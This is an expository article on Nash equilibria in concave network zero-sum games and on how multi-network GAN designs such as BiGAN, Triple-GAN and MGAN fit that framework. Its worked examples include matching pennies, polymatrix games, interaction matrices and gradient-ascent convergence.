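# Nash equilibria in concave network zero-sum games and the training of generative adversarial networks

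## Games, equilibria and adversarial training

A network zero-sum game has many players, one at each node of a graph. Each player uses a single strategy against all its neighbours, and whatever one player gains the others together lose. Computer scientists first studied these games as an unusually tractable class, and later found a use for them in machine learning. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one of them can produce realistic images or other data, and some later designs train three or more networks this way. In *Exponential Convergence of Gradient Methods in Concave Network Zero-sum Games*, Kadan and Fu (2020) treated GANs with several networks as network zero-sum games and asked when ordinary training brings every network to an equilibrium.

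### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player, which is a number that depends on what everyone chose. One strategy per player makes up a strategy profile. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. The row player wins if the coins match and the column player wins if they differ:

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
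|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum. No cell is stable, because the loser would do better by showing the other side. If the row player shows heads with probability *p* and the column player with probability *q*, the row player earns (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) on average. This is zero if either probability is 1/2, whatever the other player does. So when both toss fair coins, neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

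A profile with that property is a Nash equilibrium: no single player can gain by changing its own strategy. In symbols, *x*\* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *x*ᵢ,

$$p_i(x^*) \ge p_i(x_i, x^*_{-i}),$$

where *p*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff and *x*₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone else. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided the players may randomise.

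Randomising helped in matching pennies because it replaced each player's choice between two points with a choice along a line, and each player's payoff is linear along its own line. Linear functions are concave. A function is concave if its value at the midpoint of any two points is at least the average of its values at those points, so its graph can bend downward but not upward. In a concave game, each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy, whatever the others do. Such a game always has a Nash equilibrium if the payoffs are also continuous and the strategy sets are closed, bounded and convex (a convex set contains the whole segment between any two of its points).

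Without concavity, a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies may not exist. Suppose two players each pick a number between −1 and 1, and the second pays the first the square of the distance between them. The second player's best reply is always to copy the first player's number, but the first player's best reply is then to move as far away as possible, so no pair of numbers is an equilibrium.

### Why two opposed players are the easy case

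Daskalakis, Cai and Panigrahi (2010), in *Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory*, use an election to explain the central theorem. One candidate can campaign on the economy or on society, the other on morality or on tax cuts. If the second candidate chooses morality, the first gains 3 million voters by campaigning on the economy and loses 2 million by campaigning on society. If the second chooses tax cuts, the first loses 1 million with the economy and gains 1 million with society. In every case, the second candidate loses as many voters as the first gains, and vice versa.

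Suppose the first candidate has to announce a strategy in advance. An even split would gain nothing, because the rival would answer with tax cuts. The best strategy to announce is the economy with probability 3/7 and society with probability 4/7, which earns 1/7 of a million voters whatever the rival does. If the rival has to announce first instead, the best choice is morality with probability 2/7 and tax cuts with probability 5/7, which holds the first candidate to 1/7 of a million. Because the two values are equal, neither candidate loses anything by going first, and the two announced strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

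John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this always happens in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. This result is called the minmax theorem, and the common number is called the value of the game. It follows that each player earns the same payoff in every equilibrium, and that if the two players take their strategies from different equilibria, the result is still an equilibrium. Each player's best announcement is the solution to a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, so computers can find an equilibrium efficiently even when the program is large.

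### What a third player does

None of this holds with a third player, even if the payoffs still sum to zero. Daskalakis (2011) gives the argument in *Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory*. Any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a player who has no influence on the others and whose payoff is minus the sum of theirs. The new game has the same equilibria as the original.

A familiar example shows that a player's payoff in a three-player zero-sum game can depend on which equilibrium is played. Two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one prefers football and the other the theatre. If they meet, each earns 5 at their favourite event or 1 at the other, and if they end up apart, both earn 0. A passive third player loses 6 whenever the friends meet, which makes the game zero-sum. Both friends going to the theatre is an equilibrium, and so is both going to football. In a third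 equilibrium, each friend picks their favourite event with probability 5/6 and earns only 5/6 on average. The football fan therefore earns 1, 5 or 5/6, and the game has no single value. The friends also cannot combine strategies from different equilibria. If one follows the theatre plan and the other the football plan, they end up apart and earn 0.

Under standard assumptions of complexity theory, there is also no efficient algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game. Adding a passive third player can make any such game zero-sum, so three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard. Cai, Candogan and colleagues remark in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* that this makes von Neumann's theorem look very narrow. Their work on games played on graphs is the main reason to think it applies somewhat more widely.

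### The original GAN as a two-player game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, turned the problem of producing realistic data into a game between two neural networks. The generator *G* takes a vector *z* of random noise and turns it into a sample *G*(*z*), for instance an image. The discriminator *D* takes a sample and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the sample came from the real data. The two networks share one objective:

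$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is an average over real samples, and it is high when the discriminator scores them near 1. The second is an average over generated samples, and it is high when the discriminator scores them near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise *V* and the generator's weights to lower it. The discriminator's payoff is *V* and the generator's is −*V*, so the game is zero-sum.

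What would an equilibrium look like? Hold the generator fixed and write *p*_g for the distribution of its samples. At each point *x* the discriminator's best output is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)},$$

so where real samples are three times as common as generated ones, it should answer 3/4. Put this back into the objective and *V* becomes −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best by reproducing the data distribution exactly. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 everywhere, which amounts to tossing a fair coin, and *V* equals −log 4, about −1.39.

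This game is concave when the players choose functions and distributions, because *V* is concave in the discriminator's outputs and linear in *p*_g. In practice, however, training adjusts the weights of two networks, and the payoffs are not concave in those weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the generator's payoff in practice. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the crude samples with great confidence, so log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) is almost flat and the generator gets hardly any gradient. They therefore trained the generator to raise log *D*(*G*(*z*)) instead. This keeps the same fixed point and gives much stronger gradients, but the two payoffs no longer sum to zero, as Goodfellow points out in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), so this common training method is not a zero-sum game. The Wasserstein GAN, which Kandasamy uses as a teaching example in *Two Player Zero Sum Games*,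 is zero-sum. Its discriminator gives each sample a score that can be any real number, and *V* is the average score of real samples minus the average score of generated ones.

### Average iterate and last iterate

Nobody solves these games with a linear program. The networks move in small steps, and the simplest rule is gradient ascent (GA), in which each player follows the gradient of its own payoff:

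$$x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t + \eta\, \nabla_{x_i} p_i(x^t).$$

Here *x*ᵢᵗ is player *i*'s strategy at step *t* (for a network, its weights), and η is a fixed step size. All players move at the same time.

Under this rule, training can fail to reach an equilibrium, as it does in matching pennies. Let *u* = 2*p* − 1 and *v* = 2*q* − 1 be the two players' biases towards heads, so that the row player earns *uv* and the column player −*uv*. We ignore the limit of 1 on a bias, because network weights have no such limit. Gradient ascent adds η*v* to *u* and subtracts η*u* from *v*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses the same game to show that the players can circle around an equilibrium without ever reaching it.

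With η = 0.1 and a start at *u* = 1, *v* = 0, the pair goes once around the equilibrium at (0, 0) in 63 steps. Its current position, called the last iterate, is then 1.37 from the equilibrium, up from 1 at the start. The average of all the positions it passed through, called the average iterate, is only about 0.06 from the equilibrium.

A player's regret is how much more it would have earned with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A classical result is that if each player's regret per round shrinks to zero in a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. This does not guarantee that their current strategies converge. In *Training GANs with Optimism*, Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) proved that in games like the one above, plain gradient steps always cycle, but the last iterate converges under a variant that also uses the previous gradient.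 They saw the same cycling when training Wasserstein GANs.

Averaging has drawbacks in any game. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) lists two: the program must store and update the average at every step, and bad early strategies continue to worsen the result. A more basic problem with neural networks is that averaging the weights of two good networks may produce a useless one. For example, a network with two hidden units that computes max(0, *w*₁*x*) + max(0, *w*₂*x*) gives the absolute value of *x* with weights (1, −1) and also with weights (−1, 1). The average of the two weight vectors is (0, 0), which makes the network output zero for every input.

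Averaging can help GANs in practice, although Kadan and Fu conclude that it "makes little sense" for them and that the last iterate is what counts. In *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018) averaged generator weights during training and got better image quality scores across several architectures, objectives and datasets. One of their two methods discounts older weights exponentially, so it mostly combines similar networks, which probably explains why failures like the one above do little harm. But the classical guarantee for averages requires payoffs that are concave in whatever is averaged, and good scores do not establish this. A theory of the network that training actually leaves behind has to deal with the last iterate.

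### From two networks to several

The original GAN also has a characteristic failure, mode collapse, in which the generator maps many different noise vectors to the same output, or to a few similar ones, and so covers only a small part of the data. According to Goodfellow's tutorial, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, for example when the images in a batch are all views of the same dog.

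Goodfellow tentatively explains mode collapse by the order in which the players commit. If the generator commits first, it must be ready for any discriminator, so its best choice is the full data distribution. If the discriminator commits first, the generator loses nothing by sending every noise vector to the point with the highest score. Simultaneous gradient steps favour neither order, but in practice they often behave like the second. The discriminator then learns to reject that point, the generator moves to another, and this can continue indefinitely.

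One response was to train several generators against one discriminator, so that different generators could cover different parts of the data. Other researchers added a third network for different reasons. A classifier that competes with the generator or the discriminator lets a GAN use labels, often when only a few examples have them. An encoder maps data back to the noise vector and gives that vector a usable meaning.

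The theorems about two opposed players do not apply to three networks, and requiring the payoffs to sum to zero does not help by itself, as the passive player shows. Kadan and Fu noticed that the networks in these designs seemed to interact in pairs, with each network's payoff a sum of one term per link. The passive player in the story of the two friends does not fit this structure, because its loss depends on whether the two friends match and so cannot be written as a sum of separate terms for each friend. Kadan and Fu asked how much of the two-player theory holds under this restriction when payoffs are concave, and in particular whether the last iterate of gradient ascent, or of its optimistic variant, reaches a Nash equilibrium, and how fast.

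## How a zero total across the network constrains every pair of players

A network game has a finite set of players and a set *E* of links, each joining two of them. Player *i* picks one strategy *x*ᵢ from a convex set, and every link carries a two-player game. On the link between *i* and *j*, player *i* earns the edge payoff *p*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) and player *j* earns *p*ⱼᵢ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ᵢ). A player's payoff is the sum over its links:

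$$p_i(x) = \sum_{j:\,[i,j]\in E} p_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

A network game is zero-sum if the payoffs of all players add up to zero at every strategy profile *x*. Kadan and Fu call such a game concave if each edge payoff is concave in the strategy of the player who receives it, and linear if each edge payoff is linear in both strategies.

Polymatrix games, in which each player has finitely many actions and each link has a payoff table, belong to the linear case once players randomise, because an expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. A simple game with curved payoffs, which Kadan and Fu use in their experiments with ten numbers per player, looks like this with one number each:

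$$p_{ij}(x_i,x_j) = -\tfrac12 x_i^2 + c_{ij}\,x_i x_j + \tfrac12 x_j^2, \qquad c_{ji} = -c_{ij}.$$

On each link, a player loses an amount set by the size of its own number and gains an amount set in the same way by the size of its neighbour's, so the two players' payoffs sum to zero.

Because a player must use the same strategy on all its links, the game cannot be split into independent two-player games. *On a Network Generalization of the Minmax Theorem* (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2009) illustrates this with a triangle. Player *u* plays matching pennies with *v* and with *w*, for stakes of, say, 2 and 1. Players *v* and *w* play each other for far higher stakes, in a game that rewards *v* for showing heads. So *v* always shows heads, and *u* shows heads too and takes 2 from *v*. The best response for *w* is to show tails, which wins 1 from *u*. Player *u* finishes 1 ahead, although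 matching pennies on its own has a value of zero for both players.

### Zero in total, but not on each link

L. M. Bregman and I. N. Fokin introduced these games in a 1987 Russian paper and returned to them in *On Separable Non-Cooperative Zero-Sum Games* (1998). They wrote such a game as a very large, low-rank linear program and reduced it in stages to simpler programs. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou point out that this did not give a polynomial-time algorithm. They found the 1998 paper only after proving their own result, a much simpler reduction to a single two-player game. Their proof covered only networks in which every link is zero-sum by itself.

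That looks like a narrower class, and Cai and colleagues give a game that seems to lie outside it. Several evaders each choose an exit, and several inspectors each watch one exit in their own jurisdiction. Every exit belongs to exactly one inspector. An inspector wins 1 for each evader who takes the exit they are watching, and every evader who isn't caught wins 1. All other payoffs are zero. Each evader therefore adds exactly 1 to the total payoff, so the total always equals the number of evaders. Subtracting that number from any one player's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives.

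The total payoff on a single link can vary even when the total across the network is constant. Suppose there is one evader and two inspectors, A and B. If the evader leaves by one of A's exits, the payoffs on the link with A add up to 1 and those on the link with B add up to 0. If the evader leaves by one of B's exits, the two totals are swapped. The sum over both links is therefore always 1.

### What the zero total forces on a link

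The links are not free to do anything they like, though. Write the total on a link as

$$T_{ij}(x_i,x_j) = p_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + p_{ji}(x_j,x_i).$$

Now let player *i* choose between two strategies *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ, and player *j* between *x*ⱼ and *y*ⱼ, while everyone else stands still. This gives four profiles, and the network's total payoff is zero at each of them. Add the totals at (*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) and (*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ), and subtract those at (*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) and (*y*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ). The result is zero. A link that does not join *i* to *j* drops out of this sum, because its payoffs depend on at most one of the two players, so each of its values appears equally often with a plus and with a minus. Only the link between *i* and *j* is left:

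$$T_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + T_{ij}(y_i,y_j) = T_{ij}(x_i,y_j) + T_{ij}(y_i,x_j).$$

Cai and colleagues prove this for finitely many actions, and the same argument works for any strategy sets. The total on a link is therefore a function of *x*ᵢ alone plus a function of *x*ⱼ alone, so each link is zero-sum up to terms that each depend on only one player's strategy. In the security game, the total on a link depends on the evader's exit but not on what the inspector does.

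Such terms can be moved from link to link. Choose a reference strategy *r*ᵢ for every player, and subtract from player *i*'s edge payoff on the link with *j* the amount

$$f_{ij}(x_i) = T_{ij}(x_i,r_j) - T_{ij}(r_i,r_j),$$

which is how much the link's total changes when *i* leaves its reference strategy. Do the same for every player on every link. Two things follow:

- Every link now has a constant total. By the rule above, what remains of *T*ᵢⱼ after subtracting *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ) and *f*ⱼᵢ(*x*ⱼ) is *T*ᵢⱼ(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ), whatever the two players do.
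- No player's payoff changes. Summed over *i*'s links, the amounts *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ) equal the change in the whole network's payoff when *i* alone leaves the reference profile, and that change is zero.

This is the transformation of Cai and colleagues in a slightly different form. In the game with the evader and the two inspectors, suppose the evader's reference strategy is one of A's exits. Whenever the evader leaves by one of B's exits, the transformation adds 1 to its payoff on the link with A and subtracts 1 from its payoff on the link with B. The payoffs on the link with A then always sum to 1 and those on the link with B always sum to 0, while the evader's total payoff does not change.

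Cai and Daskalakis (2011) had already used this equivalence to extend the result of Daskalakis and Papadimitriou to every polymatrix game with a zero total. They argue that this is essentially the broadest class of multiplayer constant-sum games we can hope to solve efficiently, since three-player zero-sum games are hard in general. Many later papers assume zero-sum edges from the start, including Bailey and Piliouras (2019), *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, which cites the transformation as the reason. This assumption loses no generality for linear payoffs. For nonlinear payoffs, subtracting *f*ᵢⱼ can leave an edge payoff that is no longer concave, but each player's total payoff is unchanged and so remains concave, which is all the arguments below require.

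Checking directly that a network has a zero total means computing the total for every profile, and 30 players with two actions each have more than a billion profiles. Cai and colleagues show that it is enough to check one player at a time. The total is constant exactly when no player can change it by switching actions, whatever the others do, and a small linear program can test this for each pair of a player's actions. Computing the total at any one profile then shows whether the constant is zero. The rule for single links is not sufficient by itself, because it allows terms that depend on one player's action, and those terms must also cancel across that player's links. A player with only one link therefore cannot have such terms.

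### The swap identity

Take any two strategy profiles *x* and *y*. Suppose everyone is playing *y*, and ask each player in turn what it would earn by switching to its strategy in *x* while the others stay put. Then do the same with the profiles exchanged. In a network zero-sum game the two sums are opposite:

$$\sum_i p_i(x_i, y_{-i}) = -\sum_i p_i(y_i, x_{-i}).$$

This swap identity is the structural lemma on which Kadan and Fu build most of their proofs, and it follows from the rule for single links. Split both sums into edge payoffs. The link between *i* and *j* contributes *p*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) + *p*ⱼᵢ(*x*ⱼ, *y*ᵢ) to the sum on the left, and *p*ᵢⱼ(*y*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + *p*ⱼᵢ(*y*ⱼ, *x*ᵢ) to the sum on the right. Together these four terms make

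$$T_{ij}(x_i,y_j) + T_{ij}(y_i,x_j) = T_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + T_{ij}(y_i,y_j).$$

When we add over all links, the right-hand side becomes the network's total payoff at *x* plus its total payoff at *y*, and both are zero.

A zero total does not guarantee that the two sums are opposite unless the game also has the network structure. In the earlier example with two friends and a passive third player, let *x* be the profile where both friends go to football and *y* the one where both go to the theatre. A friend who switches alone earns 0, and the passive player, who has nothing to switch, loses 6 either way, so both sums equal −6.

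The swap identity also gives equilibria a kind of guarantee. Let *y* be a Nash equilibrium and *x* any profile. No player gains by deviating alone from *y*, so the sum of *p*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *y*₋ᵢ) is at most the sum of the payoffs at *y*, which is zero. By the identity, the sum of *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ) is then at least zero. This guarantee covers only the sum over all players, so an individual player can do badly, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium strategy guarantees its owner the value of the game.

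### Opposite pulls and the interaction matrix

When payoffs are smooth, the rule for links turns into a statement about derivatives. The total on a link is a function of *x*ᵢ plus a function of *x*ⱼ, so differentiating it once in each strategy gives zero. Hence the cross-derivatives of the two edge payoffs cancel:

$$\nabla^2_{x_j,x_i}\, p_{ij} = -\left(\nabla^2_{x_i,x_j}\, p_{ji}\right)^{\top}.$$

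Suppose each player's strategy is a single number. For any two players *i* and *j*, if a small increase in *x*ⱼ strengthens player *i*'s incentive to raise *x*ᵢ, then an equal increase in *x*ᵢ weakens player *j*'s incentive to raise *x*ⱼ by the same amount.

The interaction matrix *H* collects these derivatives for the whole network. Its block in row *i* and column *j* holds the derivatives of player *i*'s payoff gradient with respect to player *j*'s strategy. Opposite off-diagonal blocks are negative transposes of each other. The diagonal blocks give the curvature of each player's payoff in that player's own strategy. In linear games they are zero, so *H* is antisymmetric, meaning that *H*ᵀ = −*H*. Kadan and Fu state that *H* is antisymmetric in network zero-sum games in general, but this holds only when the diagonal blocks are zero, and they use it only for linear games. In their three-player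 test game with curved payoffs, each diagonal entry is −2.

An antisymmetric matrix has only imaginary eigenvalues (zero included), and *v*ᵀ*Hv* = 0 for every vector *v*. If the linear game has no constant terms in its gradients, the players' gradients together form the vector *Hx*. When strategies can be any real numbers, a player whose gradient is not zero can always gain by moving, so the equilibria are exactly the solutions of *Hx* = 0. In *From Scalar Games to Unconstrained Network Zero-Sum Games*, Xue and Bailey (2026) use a classical fact about antisymmetric matrices to split the game by rotating the coordinates. The result is a set of separate two-player games, each with payoffs ω*uv* and −ω*uv* for some positive number ω, plus any directions along which the gradient is always zero. Every linear network zero-sum game without limits on the strategies is therefore built from scaled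 copies of the matching-pennies game with unlimited biases, in which the payoffs were *uv* and −*uv*.

### Concave payoffs make the game monotone

Curved payoffs rule out this decomposition, but concavity supplies an inequality that does much of the same work. A concave differentiable function lies below its tangents. Apply this to player *i*'s payoff at *x*, and then at *y*:

$$p_i(y_i,x_{-i}) \le p_i(x) + \langle \nabla_{x_i}p_i(x),\, y_i-x_i\rangle,$$

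$$p_i(x_i,y_{-i}) \le p_i(y) + \langle \nabla_{x_i}p_i(y),\, x_i-y_i\rangle.$$

Add both inequalities over all players. The left-hand sides sum to zero by the swap identity. On the right, the payoffs at *x* sum to zero and so do those at *y*. Only the gradient terms remain, and after rearranging they read

$$\sum_i \langle \nabla_{x_i}p_i(x) - \nabla_{x_i}p_i(y),\; x_i-y_i\rangle \le 0.$$

A game that satisfies this inequality for all *x* and *y* is monotone. Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis, in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* (2020), credit the notion to J. B. Rosen (1965) and list zero-sum polymatrix games among the examples. Their inequality is reversed because they write it for players who minimise costs.

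If two copies of the game start at *x* and *y*, and all players move continuously along their gradients, the left-hand side of the inequality is half the rate at which the squared distance between the copies changes. The distance therefore never increases. In a linear game the sum equals *v*ᵀ*Hv* with *v* = *x* − *y*, which is exactly zero, so the distance stays constant. If every payoff is α-strongly concave, meaning that it bends downward at a rate of at least α everywhere, each of the two tangent inequalities gains an extra term −(α/2)‖*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ‖². The sum is then at most −α‖*x* − *y*‖², and the copies approach each other. Kadan and Fu note that this stronger property, called strong monotonicity, gives an alternative way to prove one of their convergence results. This argument does not cover players who take steps of a finite size.

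### Three players with one number each

The smallest network with a cycle makes all of this concrete. Let three players choose real numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, with payoffs

$$p_1 = x_1x_2 + x_1x_3,\qquad p_2 = -x_1x_2 + x_2x_3,\qquad p_3 = -x_1x_3 - x_2x_3.$$

Every product appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so each link is zero-sum. Differentiating each payoff in the player's own number gives the slopes *x*₂ + *x*₃, −*x*₁ + *x*₃ and −*x*₁ − *x*₂, and therefore

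$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1\\ -1 & 0 & 1\\ -1 & -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The characteristic polynomial is

$$\det(\lambda I - H) = \lambda^3 + 3\lambda = \lambda(\lambda^2+3),$$

so the eigenvalues are 0, *i*√3 and −*i*√3.

At an equilibrium all three slopes are zero. This requires *x*₃ = *x*₁ and *x*₂ = −*x*₁, and the third equation then holds. The equilibria are the multiples of (1, −1, 1), which form a line through the origin.

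The other two directions form a two-player game. *H* maps (1, 1, 0) to (1, −1, −2), and maps (1, −1, −2) to −3 times (1, 1, 0). The two vectors are perpendicular to each other and to the line of equilibria. Once both are scaled to length 1, the decomposition of Xue and Bailey gives a single game with payoffs √3*uv* and −√3*uv*, and one idle direction along the equilibria. The speed at which gradient ascent leaves that line and the speed at which its optimistic variant approaches it both depend on √3.

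The line of equilibria is no accident of these particular coefficients. Bailey (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games*, proves that a linear network zero-sum game with unlimited strategies never has a unique equilibrium if the players together choose an odd number of coordinates. The proof takes one line. For an antisymmetric matrix with *K* rows,

$$\det H = \det H^{\top} = \det(-H) = (-1)^K \det H,$$

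so the determinant is zero when *K* is odd, and *Hx* = 0 has infinitely many solutions. If *K* is even and no player controls more than half of the coordinates, almost every such game has exactly one equilibrium. Kadan and Fu's test game with three players and ten numbers each has *K* = 30, so a random choice of coefficients will almost surely give it a single equilibrium.

A zero eigenvalue can also leave a game with no equilibrium. Suppose we add *x*₁ to player 1's payoff in the example and subtract it from player 2's. The total is still zero and player 2's slope is unchanged, but player 1's slope becomes *x*₂ + *x*₃ + 1. The slopes of players 2 and 3 are both zero only when *x*₂ + *x*₃ = 0, and player 1's slope is then 1, so the three slopes are never all zero. If the strategy sets were bounded, the game would have an equilibrium at the edge of the allowed range.

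### What two players have and a network lacks

A linear program still finds the equilibria of a polymatrix game whose payoffs sum to zero across all players, and letting players correlate their choices adds essentially nothing new. But Cai and colleagues use examples with only three players and a few coins to show that three familiar properties of two-player zero-sum games no longer hold.

Exchangeability can fail in a network zero-sum game, meaning that combining strategies from different equilibria may not give another equilibrium. Let *a* play matching pennies against *b*, *b* against *c*, and *c* against *a*, where the player named first wins if the coins match. If all three show heads, each wins one game and loses the other, and switching to tails would only swap the two results. So this is an equilibrium, and so is the profile in which all three show tails. Now combine the two by letting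 *a* show tails while *b* and *c* show heads. Player *c* loses both of its games, for a payoff of −2, and could earn 2 by switching to tails, so this profile is not an equilibrium.

This game has the same payoffs as the three-player example once we describe each player by its bias towards heads, relabel *c*, *b* and *a* as players 1, 2 and 3, and reverse the sign of *x*₂. The line through (1, −1, 1) then becomes the set of profiles in which all three players have the same bias. Every such profile is an equilibrium, but the players have to agree on which bias to use.

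Everyone earns zero in all of these equilibria. To show that payoffs can differ, Cai and colleagues use a chain: *a* plays matching pennies with *b*, and *b* with *c*, but *a* can only show heads. As before, the first-named player wins if the coins match. Suppose *c* shows heads. Then *b* wins one game and loses the other whatever it does, so it is indifferent. Player *c* is content with heads as long as *b* shows tails at least half the time. This gives a whole range of equilibria:

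| How often *b* shows tails | Payoff of *a* | Payoff of *b* | Payoff of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3/4 of the time | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*b*'s choice does not change *b*'s own payoff, but it shifts payoff from *a* to *c*. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because if one player's payoff is the same under two strategies, the other's must be too.

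In the same chain, no equilibrium contains *c*'s max-min strategy, the one that maximises its worst-case payoff. That strategy is to toss a fair coin, which guarantees 0. But if *c* tosses a fair coin, *b* cares only about its game with *a* and always shows tails, so *c* would do better with heads. In every equilibrium *c* always shows heads, which would lose 1 if *b* also showed heads. An equilibrium strategy in a network is a good reply to the neighbours' equilibrium strategies but, unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, it does not protect the player if the neighbours play something else.

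## Which GANs with several networks are network zero-sum games

Kadan and Fu motivate their theorems with six GAN designs that train three or more networks. One has several generators, two add a classifier and three add an encoder. According to their introduction, these designs "all give rise to network zero-sum games", but they do not write out the payoffs on the links in the main text. Four of the six designs cover every pattern. BiGAN adds an encoder, the three-player GAN adds a classifier that competes with the generator, Triple-GAN adds a classifier that competes with the discriminator, and MGAN has several generators. The original papers give an objective and a training procedure for each design, and the procedure often differs from the objective.

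### The test for a link

GAN papers usually omit from each network's loss the terms that the network cannot influence, so the payoffs may not sum to zero. In the original GAN, for instance, the discriminator's payoff includes an average over real samples, while the generator trains only on the scores of its own samples. The two payoffs therefore sum to the average over real samples. Subtracting this average from the generator's payoff makes the sum zero without changing training, because a term that depends only on other players' strategies changes neither a player's best response nor its gradient.

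The same repair works on any link where the two payoffs add up to a function of *x*ᵢ plus a function of *x*ⱼ. We subtract the function of *x*ᵢ from player *j*'s payoff and the function of *x*ⱼ from player *i*'s. If the sum does not split like this, no such repair exists. We could still make the network's total zero by subtracting the surplus from a third player's payoff, but that payoff would then contain a term that depends jointly on the other two players' strategies, so the game would no longer be a network game.

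An edge counts as zero-sum here if the sum of its two players' payoffs splits into one term per player. It is a coordination edge if both players maximize the same quantity. Some edges are neither.

### A discriminator facing an encoder and a generator

Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Learning*, added an encoder *E* to the GAN and called the result a Bidirectional GAN, or BiGAN. The generator turns a noise vector *z* into an image *G*(*z*), and the encoder turns a real image *x* into a vector *E*(*x*). The discriminator sees an image together with a vector, and has to tell whether the pair came from the encoder or the generator. Dumoulin, Belghazi and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarially Learned Inference*, arrived at the same game independently and called it ALI. The objective is

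$$V(D,E,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x,E(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z),z))],$$

which the discriminator raises and the other two networks lower.

One term involves only *D* and *E*, and the other only *D* and *G*, so the graph is a star with the discriminator at the centre. On each link, the discriminator's payoff is the corresponding term and the other network's payoff is its negative, so both links and the whole game are zero-sum.

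The encoder and the generator have no link, since neither receives the other's output. They are still each other's inverse at the optimum. If the encoder mapped *x* to *z* but the generator mapped *z* to a different image, the pair (*x*, *z*) could only have come from the encoder, and a perfect discriminator would classify it correctly.

This objective also defines a two-player game, with the discriminator on one side and the encoder and generator together on the other. Donahue and colleagues update the encoder and generator in a single step. Every network zero-sum game whose players split into two groups, with links only between the groups, reduces to a two-player game in the same way. Once the other group's strategies are fixed, each member's payoff depends only on its own strategy, so a group can gain by a joint deviation only if some member could gain alone. The two-player game has the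 same equilibria and gradient steps as the original, and concave payoffs stay concave. For example, in the chain of matching-pennies games from *a* to *b* to *c* where *a* can only show heads, *a* and *c* form a group against *b*. Across the equilibria, *a*'s payoff ranges from −1 to 0 and *c*'s is the negative of *a*'s, so the group's total payoff is always 0.

Results on two-player zero-sum games do apply to BiGAN's objective, although Kadan and Fu write that they "do not apply to these architectures". The network theory is needed only when the graph contains a cycle of odd length, such as a triangle, because the players then cannot be split into two groups with no edges inside either group.

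### Two changes that break the zero total with only two players

Neither BiGAN nor ALI actually trains on *V* alone. A confident discriminator leaves the other networks with almost no gradient, as in the original GAN, so both groups trained the encoder and generator to raise a different quantity,

$$V' = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1-D(x,E(x)))] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log D(G(z),z)].$$

Goodfellow and colleagues had made this change to the generator's payoff, which is known as the non-saturating loss. Let *d* be the discriminator's output on a generated sample, and suppose the network computes *d* with the logistic function, which maps a raw score to the range from 0 to 1. If *d* = 0.01, the generator's gradient with respect to the raw score has size 0.01 under the original loss and 0.99 under the non-saturating loss. If *d* = 1/2, the size is 1/2 under both, so the change does not move the equilibrium.

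On such a sample, the discriminator earns log(1 − *d*) and the generator now earns log *d*. Their sum is −1.39 when *d* = 1/2 and −4.62 when *d* = 0.01, and both networks together determine *d*. A toy model known as the Dirac GAN shows that the sum does not split. All real samples are at 0, the generator puts all of its samples at a number *g*, and the discriminator gives a sample at *x* the raw score θ*x*. On a zero-sum link, the two players' effects on each other's incentives would have to be exact opposites:

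| Position | Loss | Effect of θ on the generator's incentive | Effect of *g* on the discriminator's incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = *g* = 1 | Original | 0.93 | −0.93 |
| θ = *g* = 1 | Non-saturating | 0.07 | −0.93 |
| θ = *g* = 0 (equilibrium) | Either | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The opposite pulls still cancel at the equilibrium. This also holds for larger GANs if the discriminator at their equilibrium outputs 1/2 for every possible input, because its score is then flat and the terms that would prevent the cancellation are zero. A theory of zero-sum networks can therefore describe training with the non-saturating loss near such an equilibrium, but not how training gets there.

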